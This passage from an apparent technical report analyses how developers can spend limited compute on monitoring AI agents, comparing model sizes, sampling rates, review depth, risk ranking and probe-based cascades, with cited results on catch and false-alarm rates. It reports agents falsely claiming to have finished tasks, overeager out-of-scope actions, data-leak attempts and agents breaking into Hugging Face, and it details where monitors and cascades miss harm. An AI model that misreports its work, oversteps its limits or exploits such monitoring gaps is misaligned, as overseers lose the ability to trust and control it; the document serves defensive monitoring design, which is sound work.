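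For simple judgments, a larger prompted model may add little. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared four models' labels with 900 human labels, which covered nine kinds of failure in each of 100 agent records. GPT-4o-mini matched 94.9% of the human labels for $0.31. The larger GPT-5.4 matched 96.4% for $4.89, making about 14 fewer errors at 16 times the price. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched 96.2% for $0.17. However, the agents were answering maths and general knowledge questions, and high accuracy is easy to reach if most records contain few of the nine failures.

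A monitor's size also doesn't reliably predict its false alarm rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found high false alarm rates for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Miss rates across all the models ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Some of this spread probably comes from differences in how cautious the models are, which a developer could adjust with a threshold.

Capability seems to matter more when the monitor has to work out what the user wanted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that stronger models were better at judging both risk and the user's intention. The monitor they describe for OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses GPT-5.4 with little reasoning. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's sandbox.

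Claude Code's monitor also makes mistakes about intention. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Both companies use a capable model and limit its reasoning, which seems sensible for judging intention.

### A trained detector against large models

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the strongest case for a small monitor. It studies false success, where an agent reports finishing a task that it hasn't finished. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but the database has no record of one. Advani trained a detector that counts words and pairs of words and feeds the counts into a set of decision trees, and compared it with five large models given various instructions. When each method flagged 10% of the records, the detector found 72%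 of the false successes, while the best large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%.

The real gap is probably much smaller, because the two figures seem to come from test sets with different shares of false successes. The published precision and catch rates imply a share of about 7% for the detector's test records and 45% for the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the records could catch only about 22% of the false successes.

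A fairer measure is how often each method scored a random false success above a random genuine one. The detector did this 83% of the time on tasks that weren't in its training data, and the judge 64%. If the scores follow bell curves and 7% of records are false successes, flagging 10% of records would catch about 46% of the false successes with the detector and 20% with the judge. The same calculation gives the published 72% for a detector that scores 94%, which was Advani's result when the training and test records could share tasks. The detector is still clearly more accurate, and it takes about a millisecond per record, compared with four seconds for the judge.

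Training on this specific failure mattered because the judges took a confident closing message as a sign that the agent had finished, and false successes nearly always end with one. Removing that message raised Sonnet's score from 58% to 64%, another case where reading less helped. Giving it the full task specification didn't improve on that. The detector, by contrast, could learn from labelled examples that confident language can accompany failure.

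On a second benchmark, the agents left no closing message, only a list of calls to apps. In false successes, the agent often looked things up repeatedly, then declared the task complete without making the calls that would have changed anything. A detector trained on these lists scored 95%, while the best judge scored 54%. On both benchmarks, a neural network with 184 million parameters did about as well as word counts, so the labels seem to have mattered more than model size. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

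The detector did much worse on unfamiliar work. When Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to between 66% and 70%, depending on the version. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, a simple linear version recovered to 83%, but the version with decision trees fell from 66% to 54%, probably because it fitted the few new examples too closely. A developer who retrains a detector for new work therefore needs to test it again. Detecting a harm that nobody has labelled yet still requires a monitor that can follow general instructions.

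### What to cut first

The order below starts with the cuts that seem least likely to lower accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from a single company or benchmark, so this order is a starting point for tests on the developer's own records.

| Order | What to cut | Cut it if | Keep it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeated processing of the same text, through caching | Reviews are frequent and earlier text stays the same | Reviews are so rare that the cache expires |
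| 2 | The agent's explanations of its actions | The monitor judges what the agent did | The monitor looks for bad intentions in the agent's reasoning |
| 3 | Long tool outputs | The user's messages and the commands settle most cases | The answer depends on a fact that the developer can't supply in a shorter form |
| 4 | Model size | The failure is well defined and labelled examples match the agent's work | The answer depends on what the user meant, or the harm is new |
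| 5 | The user's messages, relevant code and facts about the environment | Tests on long, realistic records show no loss | Any of them could decide whether the action is harmful |

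## Dividing a fixed budget between more reviews and deeper reviews

Even after a developer has reduced the compute used per review, the budget may be too small to cover every action. The developer then has to choose between reviewing many actions quickly and reviewing a few thoroughly. If the developer picks actions at random, the best depth is the one that catches the most harm per unit of compute, which is often fairly shallow. Deeper reviews of fewer actions become a better choice when records are long or when there are too few people to handle false alarms.

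### Catch rate per unit of compute

Suppose the monitor reviews a random share of actions, all at the same depth. Let B be the budget per action, c the cost of one review and r the catch rate at that depth. If a review costs more than B, the monitor can cover only B / c of the actions, so:

share of all harm caught = coverage × catch rate = (B / c) × r

B is the same at every depth, so the best depth is the one with the highest r / c. Here is a made-up example with a budget of 50 units per action:

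| Cost of one review | Coverage | Catch rate | Share of all harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 56% | 30% | 17% |
| 120 | 42% | 60% | 25% |
| 300 | 17% | 75% | 12.5% |

On a fixed budget, the middle depth catches the most harm. Going from 90 to 120 units of compute per review uses a third more compute and doubles the catch rate. Going from 120 to 300 units uses 2.5 times as much compute but raises the catch rate by only a quarter. The 300-unit monitor is the most accurate of the three per review, but it catches the least harm in total because the budget covers fewer reviews.

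The developer could have ruled out the deepest review without testing it, because with 17% coverage it could catch at most 17% of all harm. More generally, if a monitor catches over half of the harm it reviews, a review that uses twice as much compute can't catch more harm in total on the same budget under random selection.

The best depth stays the same until the budget is large enough to review every action at that depth. In the example, that happens at 120 units per action, and any further compute has to go into deeper reviews. With 150 units per action, the developer could give every action the 120-unit review and upgrade one in six to the 300-unit review, which would catch 62.5% of harm. Giving half of the actions the 300-unit review would use the same compute but catch only 37.5%. Even so, each unit used for upgrades catches only a sixth as much harm as a unit used for the 120-unit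 reviews.

A developer who has plotted an accuracy curve can find the best depth by drawing the steepest straight line from the origin that still touches the curve. The line meets the curve at the depth where r / c is highest.

### The cost of reading

The same rule usually counts against very shallow reviews, because a monitor has to read the record before judging it. Suppose that reading takes 80 units in the example, leaving the three reviews 10, 40 and 220 units for reasoning. The shallowest review then uses almost nine tenths of its compute on reading and stops before making much use of what it read.

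With those amounts of reasoning and the same catch rates, the best depth depends on the cost of reading:

| Cost of reading the record | Best amount of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Under 20 units | 10 units |
| 20 to 680 units | 40 units |
| Over 680 units | 220 units |

Long records therefore favour deeper reviews of fewer actions, and anything that reduces the compute needed for reading favours broader coverage. If caching cut the compute for reading from 80 units to 8, a review with 40 units of reasoning would use 48. The budget of 50 would then cover every action and catch 60% of harm, compared with 25% before. At low coverage, though, the cache will often have expired between reviews, so the developer should calculate with the uncached figure.

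A more realistic example uses the prices and record length from the previous section. Without caching, 1,823 tokens of reasoning add about 6% to the cost of a review, so reasoning is worthwhile if it raises the catch rate by more than 6%, say from 60% to 64%. With caching, reasoning adds about 56%, so the catch rate would have to rise from 60% to about 94%. The rough estimate for Claude Code's monitor was that reasoning raised the catch rate from just under 60% to 83% at the same false alarm rate. If that estimate applied here, reasoning would be worth its cost without caching but not with it. A developer who can already afford to review everything without reasoning should still spend the rest of the budget on reasoning.

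### Room for false alarms

So far, the comparison has assumed the same false alarm rate at every depth. But a monitor that covers more actions also raises more false alarms at the same rate, and somebody may have to investigate them. If people can handle only A false alarms among N actions, the highest false alarm rate the monitor can run at is roughly:

f = A / (N × coverage)

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and the team has time to investigate 10 false alarms. The developer has enough compute for either a shallow review of every action or a deep review of a random tenth of them. The shallow monitor needs a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and at such a strict threshold it may catch only 5% of harmful actions. The deep monitor reviews 1,000 actions, so its false alarm rate can be 1%. If it catches 80% of the harmful actions it reviews, it catches 8% of all harmful actions, which is more than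 the shallow monitor catches.

With more room for alarms, the shallow monitor wins. The first row below repeats the example, and the other rows assume that each monitor's scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory:

| Room for false alarms | Harm caught by a shallow review of everything | Harm caught by a deep review of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 8% |
| 20 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
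| 30 | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 19% | 9.7% |

The deep monitor reviews only 10% of actions, so it can't catch more than 10% of all harm, however many alarms the team can handle. The shallow monitor catches more harm as its threshold falls, and it overtakes the deep monitor at about 26 false alarms.

A limit on alarms isn't a reason to review fewer actions if the developer has enough compute to review them all. With ten times the compute and the same limit of 10 false alarms, the developer could run the deep monitor on everything and would catch about 53% of harm. The deep monitor does better in the first row because it is much better at distinguishing harmful actions from the most suspicious harmless ones.

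Before choosing how deep each review should be, the developer therefore needs to know how many alarms people can handle. When coverage differs, it is fairer to compare monitors at the same number of false alarms than at the same false-alarm rate. Thousands of false alarms may be acceptable in Claude Code, where a refusal seldom needs a person's attention, but far fewer would be acceptable among the alarms that page OpenAI's staff. Ten of those, at up to 30 minutes each, could take five hours.

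### Harm that repeats

Two monitors can catch the same share of harmful actions on average but let different ones through. For example, a monitor that reviews a random tenth of actions and recognises every harmful action it sees catches 10% of harmful actions on average. So does a monitor that reviews every action but recognises only a tenth of the kinds of harm.

Now suppose that an agent keeps making the same mistake, such as deleting branches on the server whenever a user asks it to tidy up. If a random review has a chance q of catching each act, its chance of catching at least one of k acts is:

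1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Harmful acts of the same kind | Deep review of a random tenth finds at least one | Shallow review of everything finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |

The shallow monitor either recognises this kind of harm or doesn't, so repeating the harm doesn't make detection more likely. It misses all 20 acts 90% of the time. The deep monitor gets a new chance with each act. If it recognised only 80% of the acts it reviewed, and its misses were independent, it would still find at least one of the 20 acts 81% of the time.

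Catching one bad act can have benefits well beyond that act, because the developer can then search old records for the same pattern, fix the agent's instructions and add the case to the monitor's test set. But at 10% coverage, random review misses an average of nine bad acts before it catches the first.

Both monitors have the same 10% chance of catching a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database. For such acts, the developer should choose the monitor that catches the larger total share of harm.

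The deep monitor does better because the shallow one makes the same error every time, just as repeated votes can share an error. If the 20 acts were all of different, unrelated kinds, the shallow monitor would also have about an 88% chance of recognising at least one.

How the developer draws the sample also affects the chance of finding a problem. Reviewing whole sessions takes less compute than reviewing scattered actions, because the monitor reads each record once and can judge many actions from it. But if all 20 acts happen in one session, a random tenth of sessions includes that session only 10% of the time. When it does, the monitor sees all 20 acts, so the average share of harm caught is the same as with scattered actions. Spreading the reviews over as many sessions as possible is better for a developer who mainly wants to learn about new problems early.

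### More solutions or more checks

The closest experiments on dividing a fixed budget come from maths problems. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared two ways for a language model to use extra compute on a problem. It could write more solutions and take the most common answer. Or it could write fewer, check each one several times and pick the solution with the best average score. With S solutions and V checks per solution, the compute is proportional to:

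S × (1 + λ × V)

λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. In the main experiment, λ was 2, so generating one solution and checking it 32 times took as much compute as generating 65 solutions without checking them.

When Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for checking solutions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 checks per solution needed eight times as much compute as majority voting to match its accuracy. Earlier comparisons had made checking look efficient because they counted only the solutions, and checking needed a quarter as many. With 128 times the compute, checking did 3.8% better than the best majority-vote result.

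With a small budget, writing more solutions worked better than checking them. The vote among solutions stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and checking became worthwhile only at larger budgets. The same pattern appeared with larger models, a reasoning model and science questions. Checking helped more on hard problems. On problems from the 2024 AIME, it almost doubled the success rate, but with 256 times the compute.

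For budgets large enough to make checking worthwhile, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split would therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

A monitor's developer shouldn't copy these exponents. Each extra solution is another attempt at the same problem, and one good attempt may be enough. But reviewing an extra action doesn't help the monitor catch a harmful action it skipped, unless the agent repeats the harm. The maths model could also pick an answer by voting, without checking any solutions, whereas a monitor has no comparable way to judge actions without reviewing them.

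The same way of counting compute does apply to monitors. A monitor that looks better per review can be worse per unit of compute, and a comparison that ignores the extra compute used by deeper reviews will favour them. The quality of the check may also matter more than how the developer divides the budget. A model trained to check solutions needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a model without that training needed to reach the same success rate.

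### Checking at intervals

A monitor can wait and review several actions at once instead of skipping some. Every action then gets some review, and the monitor reads its instructions and the earlier record only once per batch. In the earlier example, reading took 80 units and the budget was 50 per action. A monitor that checks after every ten actions has 500 units per check, which leaves 420 for reasoning after reading, or 42 per action. If it judged each action as well as it would when reviewing that action alone, it would catch about 60% of all harm, compared with 25% for random single reviews.

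That is a big assumption, because the monitor has to read all ten actions since the last check to find the one that is harmful. Checking only after every ten actions also delays the review, so the agent takes an average of 4.5 more actions after a harmful one before the monitor sees it. That may be acceptable for a bad edit to a file, but it is too late for data that the agent has already sent to an outside server.

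OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents ran only at the end of a session. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that it used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the agents' tool use and reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. A monitor that runs this late can help prevent further harmful acts but not the first.

The best evidence on how often to check again comes from models solving maths problems. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a model write several partial solutions at a time. A second model, the verifier, scored them at regular intervals and kept the most promising. Verifiers usually score after every step, but more than half the time, one verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps, so many of these checks probably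 added little.

With a strong solver, checking every third step reached about 88% accuracy, while checking every step used four times as much compute to reach about 87.5%. On the same problems, a weaker solver with no special maths training did best when every step was checked, presumably because it went wrong more often.

The evidence is mixed on whether harder problems need more frequent checks. Within one set of school competition problems, the harder ones did. On the AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks tended to work better once the budget was reasonably large. Chen and colleagues suggest that the solvers may have gained more from exploring widely, or that the verifier was less reliable on these problems.

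They also found that a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every second step did worse on small budgets than a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checked every step, but reached higher accuracy on large budgets. This resembles the result for solutions and checks, where deeper review also became worthwhile only after the option that used less compute had stopped helping.

These savings are a poor guide to how much compute a monitor would save, because the formula used to estimate compute counts each check as the work of processing a single token, however long the solution is. Most of the measured savings came from writing fewer partial solutions, not from checking less. Checking late is also riskier with an agent, which can do real damage before the check, than in this experiment, where it only wastes some compute. The results do suggest that checking after every step may be unnecessary,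 so a developer could reasonably test longer intervals on their own agents.

### Severity and whether a review would help

Random selection treats every action as equally worth reviewing, but deleting a database matters more than a badly named file. A developer who can estimate these differences can put the reviews where they would prevent the most damage. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, give a formula for ranking a language model's answers for review, which also works for actions:

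value of a review = risk × chance that intervening helps × severity / cost of the review

Risk is the probability that something is wrong. The table applies the formula to four invented cases in which a review uses 100 units of compute and the monitor is equally good at spotting harm.

| Action and time of review | Chance of harm | Severity | Share of damage a flag prevents | Damage prevented per 1,000 units |
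|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to an outside server, before it runs | 2% | 20 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Deletion of a remote branch, before it runs | 0.5% | 20 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Upload to an outside server, an hour later | 2% | 20 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Edit to a project file, before it takes effect | 0.5% | 1 | 100% | 0.05 |

Ranking by risk alone would put the late review of the upload ahead of the review of the deletion, although the late review prevents less than half as much damage. Reviewing the upload an hour earlier makes that review ten times as valuable, a bigger gain than most changes to the monitor could bring.

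Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With a budget of 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by the full formula left 60.0%. The lowest possible figure is 60.0%, since 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers.

But the two rankings selected different errors. The risk ranking selected about 43 wrong answers that could be corrected mechanically from the source, while the full formula selected about 102. After those corrections, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the full formula.

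When the researchers weighted the remaining errors by severity, the full formula did worse than the risk ranking, leaving 67% of the weighted total unreviewed compared with 55%. This happened because the formula's weights favored wrong numbers over wrong conclusions. A wrong number had a severity of 1 and was fully fixable, so it scored 1.0 before the formula factored in risk. A wrong conclusion had a severity of 3, but the researchers rated its fixability at only 0.2, so it scored 0.6. The queue therefore included 93% of the wrong numbers and left out most of the wrong conclusions. It included none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

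A flag from an agent monitor may be useful even if nobody can undo the act, because a person can stop the agent, revoke its access or warn whoever is affected. The experiment gave no credit for such responses. Unless a developer counts them when estimating how much a review would help, the formula will direct reviews away from some of the worst harms.

The evidence is also fairly thin. Park and colleagues set the weights by hand, wrote the errors themselves and assumed that every review used the same amount of compute. Most of the heavily weighted kinds of error also counted as fixable, so the test favoured the formula. When the researchers raised both parts of the fixability score by 0.2, the formula's advantage disappeared. The formula is a sensible way to set priorities, but it depends on guesses, and a developer should vary them before relying on its results.

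### Keeping some reviews random

A ranking can put unsafe actions at the bottom, and the developer won't discover these mistakes if those actions are never reviewed. Keeping part of the budget for random reviews helps the developer find them. Random reviews also supply labelled actions from current work, which the developer needs to set thresholds and redraw the accuracy curve.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and the budget allows 1,000 deep reviews. The developer reviews the 900 actions that are most valuable to review, plus a random sample of 100 from the rest. Compared with reviewing the top 1,000, this loses less than a tenth of the benefit, because the 100 reviews given up are the least valuable of the 1,000.

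After 30 days, the random sample has 3,000 actions. If the monitor finds no harm in them, the developer can be 95% confident that harm it would recognise makes up less than about 0.1% of the rest. However, 0.1% of the rest would still be about 100 harmful actions a day.

Each harmful action in the sample represents about 1,000 harmful actions overall, because each action had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. The developer can also sample some types of action more heavily, as long as it knows the chance of selection for each type. If deletions have a 1% chance and edits have a 0.1% chance, each harmful deletion found represents 100 harmful deletions, and each harmful edit represents 1,000 harmful edits.

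Random reviews are a poor way to stop rare harm. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, 100 random reviews a day will find one about once every three years. Their main purpose is to measure what the ranking misses, so a small share of the budget is probably enough once the ranking has a good record. A new agent or a new kind of work justifies a larger share.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic among the ways OpenAI evaluates its monitors. The first two cover only harm that somebody has already noticed or thought of. An audit can find some of the harm they miss if it includes actions that no monitor flagged.

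### OpenAI's wider coverage

A ranking can leave out work that needs monitoring, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Until that summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest because they combined the most capable models with access to tools, networks and sensitive systems. Other training runs and other uses of models with tools could go unmonitored.

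The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running a cybersecurity benchmark. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the monitor missed them because it wasn't running. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators test separately whether monitors run everywhere the developer uses its agents and whether they would detect an agent that had gone rogue.

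OpenAI said its current monitor would have caught the agents more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence about the monitor's catch rate, because the company made the claim after the incident, about a case it had already studied. The argument for wider coverage doesn't depend on this claim, since no monitor, however accurate, can catch anything in work it doesn't review.

A small random sample might have been enough to raise the alarm. Henry reports that investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. If 300 of these contained something a reviewer would have flagged, a random review of 1% of transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Whether the review would have found it before the breach depends on how quickly the transcripts were reviewed.

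OpenAI instead moved to reviewing everything in the categories that worried it. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring. The monitoring requirements described earlier, which start at Sol's level, were in place by August 18. They are broader for Astra because OpenAI concluded on August 7 that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI says Astra has "universal monitoring" across all agentic applications.

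The company still prioritizes by risk, but it now judges risk mainly by the model's capability. The new requirement doesn't cover weaker models or ordinary use of models between Sol's level and Astra's. This approach is safer because a developer can measure a model's capability in advance more easily than it can guess which workload will go wrong. It also uses more compute, although most activity gets only a first check that uses very little.

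## Screening everything cheaply and examining a few cases closely

A cascade is a sequence of monitors in which one that uses little compute selects the cases that a more compute-intensive one reviews. It lets a developer give every action some review and still examine the most suspicious ones thoroughly. In Fayyazi and colleagues' comparison, a budget of 20% of the agent's compute was enough for a reasoning review of 5% of Qwen3.8's actions. A random 5% of actions contains about 5% of the harmful ones. If a probe that uses almost no compute selected the 5% instead, and its selection included 80% of the harmful actions, the reviewing model would examine 16 times as many harmful actions on the same budget.

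The drawback is that a harmful action usually gets no further review once the low-compute monitor has cleared it. Some published cascades save a lot of compute with little or no loss of accuracy. A few do far worse than the higher-compute monitor would on its own, mostly because the low-compute one misses harm it wasn't built to recognise.

### The arithmetic of two stages

In the simplest design, the first stage reviews every action, and only the actions it flags go on to the second stage, which gives the final verdict. Let c₁ be the cost of a first-stage review, c₂ the cost of a second-stage review and e the share of actions that go forward. Then:

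average cost per action = c₁ + e × c₂

overall catch rate = first-stage catch rate × share of those catches that the second stage confirms

The second stage can remove flags but can't add any, so the cascade's catch rate and false alarm rate can't exceed those of the first stage. If the first stage catches 70% of harmful actions, the cascade catches at most 70%.

Claude Code's monitor has this design, although fixed rules first decide which actions need a review. File reads, searches and project edits skip review, and so does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. The user can inspect and undo project edits through version control. The monitor reviews all other actions: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, file operations outside the project, and the launch of subagents, which are agents that take on part of the task.

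When auto mode starts, it also switches off the user's broadest rules, such as blanket permission for shell commands or Python scripts. Otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the monitor. Anthropic accepts that its list of such rules is incomplete.

The table compares the one-token first stage with the full pipeline. The last column shows the share of first-stage flags that remain after the second stage.

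| Test set | Flagged by the first stage | Flagged by both stages | Share of first-stage flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls, treated as harmless | 8.5% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 93.4% | 83% | 89% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 98.2% | 94.3% | 96% |

Suppose the second stage uses 20 times as much compute as the first. Harmful actions are rare, so about 8.5% of actions reach the second stage, and the average compute per action is 1 + 0.085 × 20, or 2.7 first-stage units. Applying the second stage's reasoning to every action would use 20 units per action.

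The factor of 20 is an assumption, and the real factor depends on how much text the monitor reads. Both stages read the same text, so the ratio between their costs shrinks as the text gets longer. At the prices used earlier for a cached record of about 150,000 tokens, a one-token answer costs 8 cents and a review with reasoning costs between 12 and 13. The cascade would then average about 9 cents per action, only 28% less than reviewing every action with reasoning. Claude Code's monitor reads a much shorter version of the record, so it probably saves more.

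### What the reasoning stage adds

In the earlier example with one harmful action in a thousand, the second stage raises precision from about 1% to 17% by clearing 95% of the false alarms. It also clears 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught, but this figure is rough because it represents only five or six of 52 actions.

These results don't show how accurate the monitor would be if it reasoned about every action, because the second stage reviewed only the actions that the first stage flagged. If its verdicts on those actions stayed the same, the monitor would catch at least 83% of overeager actions, and 89.6% if it also caught every one that the first stage missed.

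The reasoning stage alone would have a false alarm rate of at least 0.4%, and the rate could easily be higher. If it wrongly flagged one in 200 of the harmless actions that the first stage clears, the rate would more than double. Even with the highest possible catch rate, only about 9% of its flags would then be correct, compared with 17% for the cascade. A cascade can therefore be more precise than its second stage alone, because both stages have to flag an action.

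Anthropic could settle the question by running the reasoning stage once on every labelled action. Even at the prices given above for a very long record, 10,052 reviews would cost less than $1,300.

### Probes as the first stage

A probe is an attractive first stage because it adds almost no compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work behind the probes that Google now uses to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges those in between. The catch rate is then:

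overall catch rate = share of attacks above the upper threshold + share in between × language model's catch rate on those

In their tests, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash for about a fiftieth of the cost. The two figures may describe different settings, since sending 8% of equally long prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. Once the share sent to Flash passed the best level, sending more made the results worse, presumably because the probe was right more often than Flash on prompts to which the probe gave very high or very low scores.

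The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars on accuracy overlap widely. The best share of cases to send forward depends on how errors are weighted. The researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and a developer who cares more about misses would probably choose a different share.

Some of the probes missed far more attacks when inputs were long. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, where harmless text outweighed the few suspicious words. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, and it missed 3% of the long attacks. Both probes were trained only on short prompts. The chosen probe was still weak on attacks that built up over several turns. It missed 26% of them,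 while Flash missed 14%. An agent's record is long and builds up gradually, so a developer should test a probe on whole sessions before relying on it.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses a different rule to choose cases for closer review. Its probe detects conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The cascade sends the cases nearest to the median probe score to a language model, then averages the two scores. With 40% of cases going to a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, the cascade ranked cases as well as that model did when it reviewed every case. Other combinations also matched their language model with a third to a half of the compute.

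No cascade did better than the strongest language model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the probe alone caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. The rule of forwarding cases near the median also wouldn't suit most monitors. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median fell among the doubtful ones. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, the rule would mostly forward ordinary actions. A monitor's developer should instead choose cases near the threshold for flagging.

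*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against attempts to get dangerous help from a chatbot, gives another reason to pair a probe with a separate model. A probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of harm with a false alarm rate of 5%, and the cascade flags an action only if both do. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 81% with a false alarm rate of 0.25%. If they always make the same errors, the cascade performs no better than one monitor, at 90% and 5%. Independent errors therefore reduce false alarms but lose some catches, and the developer can recover some of those by lowering the thresholds.

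According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic's probes use all of the model's layers and classify a whole exchange, while Google's use one middle layer and classify only the prompt. Both are meant to detect people misusing a model, so their results are indirect evidence about monitors that check an agent's own conduct.

### Adding more stages

OpenAI applies the same idea to its own agents, with more stages. It lists four automated layers: probes, a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. People then respond to what these find. The later layers examine the monitored agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

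| System | First stage | What goes forward | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | One-token answer from a language model | Everything it flags | The second stage |
| Gemini | Probe on the prompt | Scores between two thresholds | The probe at the extremes, a language model in between |
| High-stakes probes | Probe on the conversation | Cases nearest to the median score | Both, through an average |
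| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Probes on every token the agent writes | Potential concerns | Later layers, then people |

With more than two stages, each one adds its cost only for the cases that reach it:

average cost = c₁ + e₁ × c₂ + e₁ × e₂ × c₃ + …

Here e₁ is the share of all actions that the first stage sends on, and e₂ is the share of those that the second sends on. An investigation that uses a lot of compute can therefore add little to the average. If 2% of actions reach the second stage and 5% of those reach the third, the third reviews only one action in a thousand. Even if each of its reviews uses 100 times as much compute as an agent's turn, the third stage uses only 10% as much compute as the agent.

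The share of harm each stage passes on also multiplies. If each of four stages passes on 95% of the harm it receives, the cascade catches 81%, and if each passes on 90%, it catches 66%. The early stages should therefore strongly favor sending cases forward, and the last stage can remove most of the false alarms.

### When the first stage meets something new

A first stage trained on past incidents can fail badly on a new kind of harm. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) trained small detectors on six families of website attack and tested them on a seventh, letting each detector pass about 5% of harmless requests to the next stage.

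One family of attacks was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the website's folder. ModernBERT, a text classifier with 149 million parameters, sent 99.8% of these attacks on to the next stage when its training data included the family, and about 55% when it didn't. For a simpler detector, which weighs short strings of characters, the share fell from 97% to 2%.

The researchers then tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, as the second stage after several different first stages. Each first stage sent Jev the 20% of requests it ranked most suspicious. Jev then selected which of these went to a slow final review, again with at most 5% of harmless requests sent on. The table gives the share of attacks that reached the final review. Neither trained detector had been trained on path traversal.

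| First stage | Path traversal | Recent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None, so Jev sees everything | 99% | 98% |
| Hand-written rules | 97% | 73% |
| ModernBERT | 79% | not tested |
| Character strings | 19% | not tested |

The hand-written rules had no training data to overfit, and they sent forward at least 89% of the attacks in every family. They did much worse on exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. Some of these exploits bypass a login with a request that looks like ordinary use. The rules gave 80% of the login bypasses a score of zero, and only 29% reached the final review.

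Jev's training data may include the older attacks, which would inflate its score on the path traversal test. But when it screened every request, it also forwarded all nine exploits published after its release. At Jev's price, a service with ten million requests a day would save about $75,000 a year by sending it only a fifth of them, which may be less than one missed break-in would cost.

ModernBERT also made many of its mistakes with high confidence. It gave 56% of the unfamiliar path traversal attacks a probability below 5% of being an attack. A cascade like Gemini's, which sends forward only the cases where the first stage's result is uncertain, could have cleared most of those attacks without further review.

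*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with coding agents. Its cascade first used 847 text patterns to classify steps that looked clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the rest. The researchers compared the cascade with each part alone on 108 harmful and 108 harmless sessions.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
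|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini on every step | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% |

Steps that the patterns flagged or cleared never reached the language model, so it couldn't correct the patterns' false alarms or misses. In return, the cascade sent only 25.8% of steps to the language model. That cut the cost by 74%, though this saved only about 22 cents per 1,000 steps.

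The cost figures come from a larger test set than the accuracy figures. On sessions built from the templates the team had used to develop the patterns, the cascade had a lower false alarm rate (26%) than the language model alone (36%), so a developer who tested only on familiar cases could easily have chosen the cascade. The sessions in the table came from new templates, so they are a better guide to unfamiliar work.

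### When the second stage is a poor bargain

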